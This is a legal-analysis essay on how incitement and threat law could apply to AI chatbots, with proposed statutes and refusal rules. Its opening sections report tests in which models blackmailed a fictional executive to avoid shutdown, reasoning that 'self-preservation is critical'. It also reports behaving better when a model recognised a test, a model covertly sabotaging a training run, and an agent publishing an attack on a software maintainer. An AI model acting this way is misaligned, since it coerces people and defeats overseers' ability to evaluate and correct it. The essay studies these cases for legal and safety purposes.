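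The emails available to the model showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, the emails also showed that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind, which made persuasion look hopeless. In one run, Claude wrote to Kyle that "all relevant parties" would receive documentation of the affair if he went ahead, and that the information would stay confidential if he canceled the shutdown.

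Fortune (2025) reports that, among the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The test was designed to leave the models few other options, so these rates don't predict how often an office assistant would blackmail its manager. They show that the behavior wasn't unique to one company's training.

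The email to Kyle is not a true threat in the constitutional sense, because telling people about an affair isn't violence. It is blackmail, which is a crime because of the demand attached to the disclosure. Blackmail probably also requires intent, not just recklessness. Justice Sotomayor notes in her *Counterman* opinion that laws against threatening people to extort something from them are centuries old, and that both Colorado and the federal government conceded that these offenses required intent.

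The models' reasoning seems to show that intent. In a log it had been told was private, GPT-4.5 wrote that the best move was to "leverage Kyle’s sensitive personal situation," and it weighed the risk of acting unethically against the "existential threat" of being wiped. Claude Opus 4 wrote that "self-preservation is critical." Salib thinks anyone would find intent if a human blackmailer had written such things. He means intent in a behaviorist sense and does not claim that the models have real intentions or experiences.

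He also has evidence that doesn't depend on the logs, which may not reflect what drives a model's behavior. In control runs where the models faced no prospect of replacement, none of them blackmailed anyone. The threat therefore depended on there being a shutdown to prevent, and the email was designed to prevent it. This is much better evidence of a functional aim than anything in Rook's reply, where the violence served no purpose anyone could identify.

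Still, a court applying *Counterman* needs a defendant who was aware of the risk. A log can show what a threat was for, but it makes a person aware of that only if someone reads it before the threat is sent. Suppose a deployer's software shows an employee the sentence about leverage along with the draft email, and the employee lets the email go out. He knows the email's contents and purpose, so a prosecutor has a human defendant with an ordinary guilty mind.

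Salib concludes that the law may have to impose duties on AI systems themselves. Butlin and Viebahn's objection about sanctions applies here, since a duty is of little use unless breaking it has consequences that matter to whoever owes it. The experiment offers a partial answer, because the prospect of replacement greatly changed the models' behavior. But the change was toward blackmail, which is a reason not to use replacement as a deterrent.

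Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed this test without blackmailing anyone. Anthropic found that training a model on examples of good behavior in very similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the model's ethical deliberation to the examples reduced it to 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far less data, and improved behavior more widely.

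The perfect scores are less reassuring because models may recognize the test. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic said Haiku 4.5 had shown so many signs of recognizing it that the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi quotes one of the original experiment's researchers, who reported that Claude blackmailed in 55 percent of runs when it had concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent when it had concluded that it was an evaluation.

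Newer models also misbehave in ways that involve no threat. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory and ordered each to carry out a training run to which it had supposedly objected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the run in 11 of 20 trials. Ten of the other eleven models never did so. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models. Because secret sabotage frightens nobody, threat law would not apply to it even if a model's logs showed clear hostility.

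### Whether a program can carry out a threat

Even a bluffer can be guilty of making a true threat, so the ability to act should matter only insofar as it affects what the recipient reasonably believes. This limits the argument, suggested by Stancil's remark that Grok is only a robot, that threats from AI can be dismissed because a program can't carry them out. A man who gets an anonymous email saying that someone will kill him can't tell whether a program sent it.

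The argument is also out of date for threats to expose or humiliate someone. In Anthropic's simulations, some models exposed the target without trying blackmail first. Zvi's account describes one run in which Claude emailed Kyle's wife and another in which Gemini sent the incriminating messages to the whole company. Kyle was fictional, but something similar has since happened to a real person.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent with its own account on the coding site GitHub proposed a small improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had set the agent up to contribute to scientific software and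 answered most of its questions in a few words, such as "respond how you want."

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He bases these estimates partly on the speed of the work and on 59 hours of continuous activity. The operator's account cannot be verified, and the estimates are careful guesses by the victim. Lynch and colleagues treat the post as an attempt to coerce him into changing his decision.

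The agent didn't threaten Shambaugh before publishing its attack on him. If it had first told him that it would publish an attack unless he accepted its code, he would have had good reason to take the threat seriously, because the agent had a website and could publish without anyone's approval. The operator would have been in a position much like xAI's. Before the first attack, the operator hadn't checked what the agent wrote, which looks careless. The file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down," but the operator may not have written it, since the agent could edit the file and the operator didn't know when the line had appeared. After the attack, the operator knew what the agent could do and left it running for six more days, so a second attack in that time would have been much harder to excuse.

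Violence is different because it still requires a physical body. An agent could try to hire a person to commit it, as GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, or it could publish someone's address to a hostile crowd. Saeedy reports that Musk wants to build Grok into humanoid robots such as Tesla's Optimus. For now, a reasonable student who read "I'll come to your house tonight" in a homework chat would know that no visit was coming. The same words might convey a real threat if they came from an agent that had his address, a payment account and a record of sending people on errands. A court should therefore consider what the system could do, and what the recipient knew about it, before treating the threat as empty.

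### Judging by the recipient alone

A test that looked only at the recipient would avoid the problem of missing intent. This approach has at least partial support. According to The Federal Docket, Justice Barrett argued in her *Counterman* dissent that the nature of true threats supports an objective standard. *The First Amendment's True Threats Doctrine Needs Updating. Counterman Ain't It*, an article in the CUNY Law Review, describes the decision as a missed opportunity to deal with abuse that relies on technology. Stancil was as exposed as he would have been if someone at xAI had planned the posts.

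How such a test would work depends on whether it asks if the recipient was in fact afraid or if a reasonable person would have been. Actual fear is a poor standard for something that talks to as many people as a chatbot does. Imagine a horror game in which a model plays a killer and tells each player that it knows where he lives. Suppose 50,000 people play it and one in 10,000 believes it:

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

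The company would have committed about five crimes by running a horror game, even though 49,995 people understood it. It would also be guilty over Gemini's message, because Reddy was afraid.

Asking how a reasonable recipient would read the output solves the problem of the horror game, but people who didn't know what they had sent would still be guilty. They are not guilty under *Counterman*, where the Court gave the examples of the sealed envelope and of a foreigner who knows no English but somehow conveys a threat in it. The Court called the second example "fairly preposterous," but chatbots have made it less far-fetched. A tenant who reads only Vietnamese can ask a chatbot to write a firm letter to her landlord in English. If the letter says that he will regret it when his children walk home from school, any reasonable landlord would call the police. The tenant is guilty under a purely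 recipient-based test but not under *Counterman*.

| | Actual fear alone | Reasonable recipient alone | *Counterman* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror game that a few players believe | Punishable | Not punishable | Not punishable |
| Gemini's message to Reddy | Punishable | Probably not | Not punishable |
| Tenant's letter in a language she can't read | Punishable | Punishable | Not punishable |
| User who kept asking for violent posts after Stancil objected | Punishable if Stancil was afraid | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording and what the user realized |

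The people most at risk of unfair punishment would be those who rely on a model to write for them, including immigrants, people who write badly, and anyone who lets an agent handle correspondence. A model can turn an innocent request into menacing prose without the sender noticing. Justice Sotomayor had a similar worry about other speakers. She mentioned the author of a drunken joke and cited research on how threatening people find rap lyrics.

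*Counterman* protects these people but leaves recipients with less protection. The first post about Stancil might have frightened him badly, yet nobody could be convicted if the user was joking and no one at xAI knew about the post. A recipient-based test would be a fairer way to decide whether to remove such a post, because removing it doesn't convict anyone of a crime.

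## Writing the test into a statute

A court applying incitement or threat law to a chatbot has to find that someone had the required state of mind about a particular message, but the people who run the chatbot usually never saw that message. A legislature can change this by specifying whose state of mind counts and what that person must have wanted or known. British law considers the state of mind of whoever controls the bot. Texas penalizes developers and deployers who intend the harm. A bill before the U.S. Senate would punish companies that know what their chatbot is doing or recklessly ignore it. None of the three uses the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin proposed.

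### Britain: whoever controls the bot

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines, and services where users share content with each other, to reduce the risk from illegal content. Companies therefore have to decide whether a post amounts to a crime, usually without hearing from whoever posted it. Under section 192, a company must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offense is present, "including mental elements," and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defense would succeed. It must base this judgment on the information reasonably available to a company of its size.

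Suppose an account on a social network posts "burn the hotel tonight" every ten minutes, and the moderators can see that it is automated. Under section 192(7), they consider the actions and state of mind of the bot's actual controller or, if they don't know who that is, of "a person who may be assumed to control the bot". Somebody presumably wrote the line and set the timer, and the moderators can reasonably infer, without knowing who it was, that this person wanted a fire.

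The subsection lets moderators assume a controller, but they still have to infer the controller's intent. That is easy for a scripted bot but hard for a language model, which may have written the sentence against its controller's wishes. The law firm Taylor Wessing also thinks it is more convincing to attribute intent when a chatbot follows rules than when it runs on less predictable AI. If the moderators can't infer intent, the content isn't illegal under the Act and the company has no duty to act on it.

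Two other provisions do not appear to solve this problem. Under section 59(12), content can amount to an offense even though a bot generated it, but Taylor Wessing reads that provision as covering the act and not the mental element. Under section 226(15), in a part of the Act headed *"Provider" of internet service*, anyone who makes a content-generating tool available on a service counts as having control over what the tool generates. That rule doesn't establish control for the purposes of section 192(7), because it applies only when deciding who provides a service that is neither a search engine nor a place for users to share content. It identifies the company that owes the duties but doesn't attribute intent to it.

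Many chatbots fall outside these rules. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Because of this limit, when Ofcom investigated X in 2026 over sexualized images made by Grok, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

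Parliament has since given ministers the power to change this. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers do that by regulation. On December 8 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It closes on January 26, 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year, according to the culture department's announcement, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

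Bringing more chatbots under the Act won't solve the problem of missing intent. Section 248 no longer limits illegal content to what users post, but it otherwise keeps the existing definition, so a company would still have to find the mental element of some offense. The power also allows ministers to amend any provision that mentions a bot, including section 192(7). They could, for example, require companies to judge a chatbot's words as if a person had written and meant them.

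### Texas: an intentional aim

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits anyone, under chapter 552 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to commit physical self-harm, harm someone else or engage in criminal activity.

The grammar is awkward, because a manner can't aim at anything. The bill the Texas Legislature first considered was clearer. It covered systems "intentionally developed or deployed to incite or encourage" the same acts, which refers to the purpose of the people who built or released them. The final wording probably means the same thing. A state lawyer could borrow from Gervais and Nay to argue that a system's own persistent behavior supplies the aim, but the sentence prohibits something a person does.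 Other parts of the chapter require a "sole intent," but this part doesn't, so a company that built a chatbot to encourage violence couldn't defend itself by showing that it also wanted subscribers.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the chapter. He must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, and he can't sue if it does. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) observes that the act prohibits only a few intentional harms but widens the state's power to investigate. After a single consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's known limitations and safeguards. This power may matter more than the prohibition, since few companies set out to encourage violence.

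### The GUARD Act: knowing what the chatbot does

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. Its original text would have punished anyone who designed, developed or made available a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent physical or sexual violence. The maximum fine was $100,000.

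The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced that text before approving the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee's version, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), covers only companies that make a chatbot publicly available, and only chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors. The listed acts are now suicide, self-injury, "imminent unlawful physical or sexual violence, or homicide," and the maximum fine is $250,000. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, the latest recorded step, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

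Under the statute, the offense is offering the chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, how it generally treats minors. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying it never saw the message in question, as it can under existing threat law.

| | Online Safety Act (Britain) | Texas act | GUARD Act, committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; ministers are consulting on covering more chatbots | In force | Bill awaiting a Senate vote |
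| Who is liable | The service, if it fails in its duties over illegal content | The developer or deployer | Whoever makes the chatbot publicly available |
| Mental state | What the underlying offense requires, in the person who controls the bot | An intentional aim | Knowledge or reckless disregard of what the chatbot does |
| Must the act be imminent? | Only if the underlying offense requires it | No | Yes for violence; no for suicide or self-injury; unclear for homicide |
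| Must harm occur? | Only if the underlying offense requires it | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | $12,000 per curable violation, $200,000 per incurable one, $40,000 a day if it continues | $250,000 per offense |

### One stabbing under three laws

Suppose a company tests a companion chatbot before launch. In 30 of 10,000 simulated conversations with angry users, the chatbot tells the user to stab someone. The manager in charge reads the result and launches the chatbot on schedule. Two months later, it tells a 16-year-old boy to stab his stepfather that night, and the boy does.

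In Britain, the company has no duties under the Online Safety Act today if the app is a private chat with no web search. If the chatbot searches the web, the Act may cover it, and the company would then have to judge whether the message was illegal. English law punishes someone who encourages a crime if he intends to encourage it or believes that it will happen. A social network's moderators can only guess who controls a bot, but this company knows that it controls its own and that its manager wanted no stabbing and had never heard of the boy. The strange result under section 192(7) is that the company best placed to prevent the message has the best grounds for concluding that it was legal.

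Ofcom could reply that section 192(7) calls for an imagined controller, who would have meant the words. That reply is weak because the subsection also refers to the actual controller where the company knows who that is.

Since June 29, 2026, section 250 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made an organization guilty of any offense that a senior manager commits within the scope of his authority. A prosecutor could use that rule against a company whose senior manager wanted the chatbot to urge violence. It doesn't help the prosecutor here, because the manager who launched the app took a risk without intending or expecting this crime.

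In Texas, the attorney general would probably lose. The test results show that the company knew about the fault, not that it was aiming at violence. The company may also have a second defense, because a defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation" through testing, including red-team testing, in which people try to provoke bad behavior. The text doesn't require the defendant to repair anything, so on a literal reading a company could find the fault, ship the product and avoid liability. The defense fits oddly with a law about intent, because a company doesn't need a test to discover its own aims. It makes more sense for a company that discovers what a rogue engineer or a supplier has built into its system.

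The GUARD Act would be the most dangerous of the three for this company. The manager knew that the chatbot told angry users to stab people, and he surely realized that some users would be teenagers. The prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that the stabbing happened. If the user had been 30, the message to him would not count, but the bill's original text would have covered it.

The company would still have two arguments. One is that 30 bad answers in 10,000 tests don't establish "the fact that" the chatbot solicits minors. The bill sets no threshold, and a rate of one in a million would make the question much harder. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* calls the bill's criminal standard vague, fairly on this point. In the original bill, the separate sexual-content offense covered a chatbot that merely "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. The drafters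 did not use that phrase for violence, which suggests that the chatbot must actually have urged a minor to commit it.

The other argument concerns the new verbs, "solicits" and "induces." The committee may have chosen them because established legal terms seemed safer, but in *Hansen* the Supreme Court read "encourage" and "induce" as criminal-law terms that require intent. A defense lawyer can therefore argue that a program without intentions can't solicit anyone. If a judge agreed, the offense would hardly ever apply. The better reading is that Congress required the company to have the guilty mind and used the verbs to describe words that would be solicitation if a person said them.

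None of these provisions would compensate the stepfather, and the Texas chapter expressly gives him no right to sue under it. He would have to sue for negligence instead.

### Whether the American texts would survive

If a model's output isn't speech, neither American text faces much of a constitutional obstacle. If it is, the level of scrutiny depends on what the law restricts. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) distinguishes laws that restrict the chatbot's message from laws aimed at something else, such as data collection. Laws that restrict the message face strict scrutiny, outside narrow exceptions such as incitement and true threats. The government must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and uses the least restrictive means, so the law fails if a milder rule would work about as well. Laws aimed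 at something other than the message face the more lenient intermediate scrutiny.

Lyons thinks relabeling the rule as product safety wouldn't avoid this. He cites *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected people who picketed a military funeral with hateful signs. The dead man's father had sued for emotional distress, a claim that isn't defined in terms of speech, but the harm came from the signs' message. Lyons expects courts to strike down laws against self-harm messages for the same reason.

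Texas's act is easier to defend because it requires an intentional aim, the strictest mental state. But its wording covers much more than incitement. The crime need not be imminent or likely, so the act seems to cover a chatbot built by activists to encourage people to block a road next year. "Harm another person" isn't limited to physical or unlawful harm, and might include merchants' losses in a boycott like the one in *Claiborne*. A Texas court could fix both problems by reading the act as a ban on soliciting specific crimes, much as the Supreme Court read the immigration law in *Hansen*. That reading would fit the chapter, which may not be construed to impose a requirement that adversely affects free speech.

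That reading doesn't save the ban on encouraging suicide, because suicide isn't a crime and so encouraging it isn't solicitation. A right-to-die group whose chatbot encouraged a dying adult to end her life would violate the ban as written. Minnesota's highest court struck down a similar ban, and a court applying strict scrutiny would probably strike down this one too, unless it limited the ban to the kind of pressure that Michelle Carter put on her boyfriend.

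The GUARD Act is more open to a First Amendment challenge because it covers recklessness, which is too low a standard for incitement. Even its "knowing" cases don't quite fit the incitement exception, because a company may know that its chatbot sometimes urges minors to commit violence without knowing that any of them will do it. The bill would therefore have to survive strict scrutiny.

Few judges would deny that preventing children's deaths is a compelling interest. The bill contains a finding to that effect, but the finding is about AI companions, while the offense covers nearly every general chatbot. Courts also decide such questions for themselves. The government would also have to show that the law addresses a real problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state hadn't shown that the games make them aggressive.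 The government has better evidence here if it can produce transcripts in which a chatbot told a particular child to do something and the child did it, because a link between one conversation and one act is easier to examine than the effect of a whole genre.

The least restrictive means requirement is harder to meet. The bill requires age checks only for companions, so a general chatbot may not know which of its users are children, and its developer would have to filter everyone. Suppose that 5 percent of the invented chatbot's 500 million daily conversations are with minors. If its filter wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in a million, about 475 adults a day lose a lawful answer, which is a small burden to accept to prevent violence. If a cruder filter blocks one in 10,000, about 47,500 adults a day lose a lawful answer because of a law meant for children. A challenger would then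 point to parental controls, or to human review of flagged conversations, as less restrictive alternatives.

Defending the legislators' position, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, that AI companies have a "diluted" speech interest compared with social media companies. That may be true, since nobody at a chatbot company chose the message to the boy, but it doesn't weaken users' interest in reading lawful answers.

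The legislators have a better answer in *Counterman*, which explained that the requirement for incitement is stricter than the one for threats because of the worry about political protest. A private message telling a 16-year-old to stab his stepfather tonight is easy to tell from a protest, so that worry mostly doesn't apply. A company that knows its chatbot sends such messages looks much like the reckless speaker whom *Counterman* allows a state to punish. *Snyder* is also easier to distinguish than Lyons suggests, because the Court relied heavily on the fact that the signs addressed public issues in a public place.

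To accept this argument, the Court would have to go further than it has gone, and in the video game case it refused to create a new exception for speech directed at children. The argument may work best within strict scrutiny, to show how little valuable speech the offense restricts. On that basis, the committee's version has a fair chance of being upheld against companies that knew, and a worse one against companies that were only reckless. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), the substitute text that Hawley offered, allows for a split result, since the rest of the law would stay in force if a court struck down one application.

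Congress could improve those chances by borrowing the Texas defense for testing and adding the condition Texas left out. The defense would protect a company that looked for the fault, but only if it also made a serious attempt to fix what it found before launch. Developers would have less reason to avoid testing or to block whole subjects out of caution, and the government could more credibly claim that it had chosen the least restrictive rule.

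## Turning the legal tests into a refusal rule

A court judges words that someone has already spoken, and it usually knows what happened next. The Supreme Court could look back at the violence in *Claiborne* and rely on witnesses in *Hess*. A model has to decide before the words exist, using only the conversation, and the user may be lying, joking or leaving out important facts.

The model may not have the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explains that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. When another company builds the model into its app, the model can't tell whether there is a separate user or what that user will do with the text.

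But a model has more options than a judge, who can only convict or acquit. It can write a milder version, answer part of the request, or tell the user how the message will sound. A mistaken refusal also does less harm than a wrongful conviction. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* recognizes this difference by saying that an answer blocked by an automatic safeguard doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. A refusal rule can therefore act on weaker evidence than a conviction needs, as long as the developer checks how many harmless requests it turns away.

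### Signals a model can observe

The nearest substitute for "directed to" is a call to a specific act. The model can check whether a text contains an instruction to commit a particular crime against a particular person or piece of property. Gemini's alleged order to destroy a truck meets this test, while the Texas chatbot's sympathy for children who kill their parents does not.

Because this signal depends on wording, it misses speakers who incite violence without explicitly calling for it. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony tells the crowd that he doesn't want to stir them to mutiny, but by the end of his speech they are leaving to burn the conspirators' houses. A model that looked only for commands would have helped him write it. That is probably acceptable for political speech, because a rule strict enough to block Antony's speech would also block many other angry eulogies.

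In the refusal rule, "imminent" means that the text specifies a time and place for the act. The model should judge imminence from when the audience will receive the text, which may be long after the request. If a user asks on Monday for a speech to give outside a courthouse on Friday, the line "go in and get him now" is imminent because the crowd will hear it seconds before deciding whether to act. A phrase such as "when he gets home" is as definite as a clock time. If a text gives only "later," the model can treat it as too indefinite, as the Court treated Hess's remark. A time and place are not grounds for refusal on their own, since ordinary invitations include both.

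Likelihood is the hardest element to observe. In a private chat, the model can look for an identified target and for signs that the user is ready to act, such as a weapon within reach, a journey already under way, or earlier instructions that the user followed. Gavalas's conversation allegedly showed all of these. For a text meant for a crowd, the model has almost no information about the listeners beyond what the user mentions. A named target is stronger evidence if it is the user's landlord than if it is a president, because people make violent jokes about presidents every day.

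For a threat, the model can apply the test of whether a reasonable recipient would fear that someone will hurt her. She isn't in the conversation, so the model has to evaluate the message as she would read it, without the user's explanation that he's only kidding. Details the user reveals about her help a lot, because an ordinary sentence can become frightening, as Counterman's messages did, if she has blocked him twice or he knows where she parks.

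The remaining element is the sender's state of mind. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model never to ask a user about his intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because a man who plans to frighten his neighbor will lie. But intent did count if the user volunteered it. In one example, the model won't give the volume of a sphere to a user who says he is building a bomb, but will give it to one who merely mentions a spherical bomb. Anyone can look up the formula, so the refusal prevents very little. OpenAI instead reasoned that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. That reason is about what an answer expresses, so it suits threats and calls to violence much better than it suits a request for a formula.

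A warning often works better than a question. If the model tells a user that the recipient will probably read his message as a threat, a user who meant no threat can change it. The tenant who can't read her own English letter learns what it says before her landlord reads it. A user who sends the message anyway is aware of the risk, as *Counterman* requires, and the conversation contains evidence of that awareness.

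### Whose words they will be

The signals should count differently for the same sentence depending on whether a chatbot is advising its user or drafting words for him to use. When Rook tells its user to go next door and hurt the neighbor, the chatbot is giving advice. If a user instead asks for a speech, a letter or a slogan, the words become his once he uses them, and he may have both an intent that a court can examine and a free-speech interest of his own.

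There is little reason to make refusal depend on a specific time, a specific place or a likely attack when the chatbot itself would be giving the advice, because people lose nothing of value if it never tells them to assault someone. The rule has to be limited to unlawful violence, though, because a woman who asks what to do if an intruder grabs her should get an answer, and "hit him and run" may be a good one.

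Consent matters for cruelty that falls short of violence. The 2025 *Model Spec* allowed a model to insult a user who asked for it, such as a short, balding professor, but otherwise ruled out gratuitous abuse. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, who says he asked only about homework, would have broken such a rule even though it wasn't a true threat.

Role-play falls between advice and drafting. When the model plays a pirate who orders the user's character to burn a ship, the order is part of the story. Once the user mentions a real address or a real knife, or asks whether any of this is real, the order is no longer confined to the story, and the model should treat its character's words as its own advice.

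Whether a model should translate a threat depends on who is asking. Suppose a woman pastes a message from her ex-husband in Portuguese and asks what it means. The model should tell her, however menacing it is, because she needs to know. If her ex-husband asks the model to translate the same message into English so that she can understand it, the model should decline. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed models to translate disallowed content that a user supplies, on the ground that the user already has it and a translation adds little risk. This exception didn't override the rules on illegal behavior, and it shouldn't, because a threat the recipient can't read won't frighten her until someone translates it.

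### What developers have published

Developers publish usage policies that limit what customers may do with a model, and separate rules, such as the *Model Spec*, for how the model should respond.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred the use of its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and for terrorism or violence. A new version took effect on November 20, 2026. The company's summary, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), lists no change to those prohibitions.

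Anthropic's policy forbids inciting or promoting violent extremism, and promoting "any act of violence or intimidation" against individuals, groups, animals or property. Taken literally, it would cover an op-ed in favor of airstrikes, which Anthropic can hardly want. An earlier version prohibited describing how to commit violent acts as well as encouraging them, which covered many crime novels. That version also named threats expressly. The current term, "intimidation", is broader because people can intimidate someone without threatening violence.

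As of December 2024, Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI barred content that facilitates violence or the incitement of violence. It allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, which protects the novelist more directly.

| | American law | OpenAI, 2025 editions | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the violence be imminent and likely? | Yes, for incitement | No | No |
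| Is favoring violence in general enough? | No | Yes, if it praises violent extremism | Yes, if it promotes violence |
| Is intimidation without a threat of violence enough? | Not under true-threat law | Yes | Yes |
| What state of mind must the user have? | Intent for incitement, recklessness for threats | None stated, though stated intent can lead to refusal | None stated |

All three companies are thus stricter than the law about content. The clearest case is OpenAI's rule against creating material that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence." Under that rule, a model would have to refuse to help the Klan leader in *Brandenburg* with his speech, even if he added a disclaimer, although the Supreme Court did not let Ohio punish him for it. The model could still quote and explain the speech for a history teacher.

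The rules are looser than the law in less obvious ways. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model to assume the best and comply when a user's purpose was unclear and nothing else forbade the answer. A jury, however, may infer recklessness from the circumstances. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

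Usage policies have another gap, because they regulate people who use a model. If Reddy did nothing to provoke Gemini's message, no customer used Gemini to frighten him. Anthropic partly closes this gap by making whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for its compliance, and this rule mentions no mental state. If Rook's deployer had built its character on Claude, Anthropic could cut the deployer off over a reply that nobody there wanted. Anthropic could enforce its contract even though *Counterman* stops the state from convicting anyone on the same facts.

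OpenAI replaced the 2025 *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026 with an edition organized around five values, including minimizing harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new edition much like the old one in philosophy and practice. The "red-line" principles, which include never using models to facilitate acts of violence, haven't changed. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model what to do in a difficult case. It is fair to expect any refusal rule to include examples that do, though easy ones are tempting when the subject is violence.

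### Two tests from outside American law

In 2012, experts convened in Morocco by the UN human rights office adopted the Rabat Plan of Action. It offers a six-factor test for incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence on national, racial or religious grounds. International law requires states to prohibit such incitement. The factors are the social and political context, the speaker's standing, intent, the content and form of the speech, how far it spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is.

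Rabat still requires intent. It treats recklessness and negligence as insufficient for a criminal offense, so on that point it is more demanding than *Counterman*. But a model can look for evidence on the other five factors. A user may mention that he leads a militia, that he will post the text to 200,000 followers, or that a mosque in his town burned last week. Meta's Oversight Board, a private body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, already applied the six factors in 2021 to Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump.

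The Rabat Plan of Action distinguishes speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that justifies only a civil or administrative remedy, and speech that is lawful but troubling. These categories suit a model well because it can respond to each differently. It can refuse to write a call to attack a mosque, offer to rewrite a leaflet that spreads a rumor about the mosque, and help with a harsh but lawful essay on religion while pointing out a false claim.

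Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against members of another group. Her definition doesn't require intent. An analyst looks at the message, audience, context, speaker and medium. Typical messages compare people to vermin, or claim that the other group is about to attack, which makes violence against it feel like self-defense.

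This framework identifies dangerous speech that a search for commands would miss. Under *Brandenburg*, a speaker may tell a frightened town that its neighbors are planning a massacre, as long as the speaker doesn't urge an imminent crime. Benesch would worry about the claim itself, even without that urging. Gemini's alleged claims that federal agents were hunting Jonathan Gavalas worked on him in a similar way, although the framework is about groups and wouldn't strictly apply to one man.

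Benesch's test is weak as a refusal rule because it covers any speech that "can" increase the risk of violence. A truthful report of an atrocity or a history lesson can increase the risk of revenge. The risk also depends on the country and the month, and the model may not have that information. Benesch's test is therefore better suited to a model's own claims, where caution deprives readers of little, than to requests for political writing. The Rabat test is safer for those requests because it sets a higher threshold for restricting speech.

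### Whether to adopt the legal line

A developer deciding what its model should refuse could adopt the courts' incitement test. The reasoning behind the test is public, including why Hess won and why Justice Rehnquist thought he should have lost. The test protected both a Klan leader and an NAACP organizer, so a company that followed it would have a good answer when customers or officials demanded that it silence one side.

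Company rules are becoming public too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for a clear public framework for how AI systems behave, and the company has dedicated the *Model Spec* to the public domain. But OpenAI warned that the 2025 public version might not include every detail, and it can issue a new edition whenever it likes. Mowshowitz used a document comparing the two texts to find out what had changed this October. People can use such comparisons to criticize OpenAI's rules, though they have no way to appeal them.

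*Law-Following AI*, a *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, makes a broader case for building the law into AI. It concerns AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do on a computer. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on such agents directly, without giving them rights, and to require developers to design them to obey the law. They fear an "AI henchman," which is loyal to whoever gives it orders and breaks the law whenever that serves its boss. Such an agent might still behave well most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. If asked to frighten a witness, it might refuse to send the message from its boss's own account and then send it from an anonymous one.

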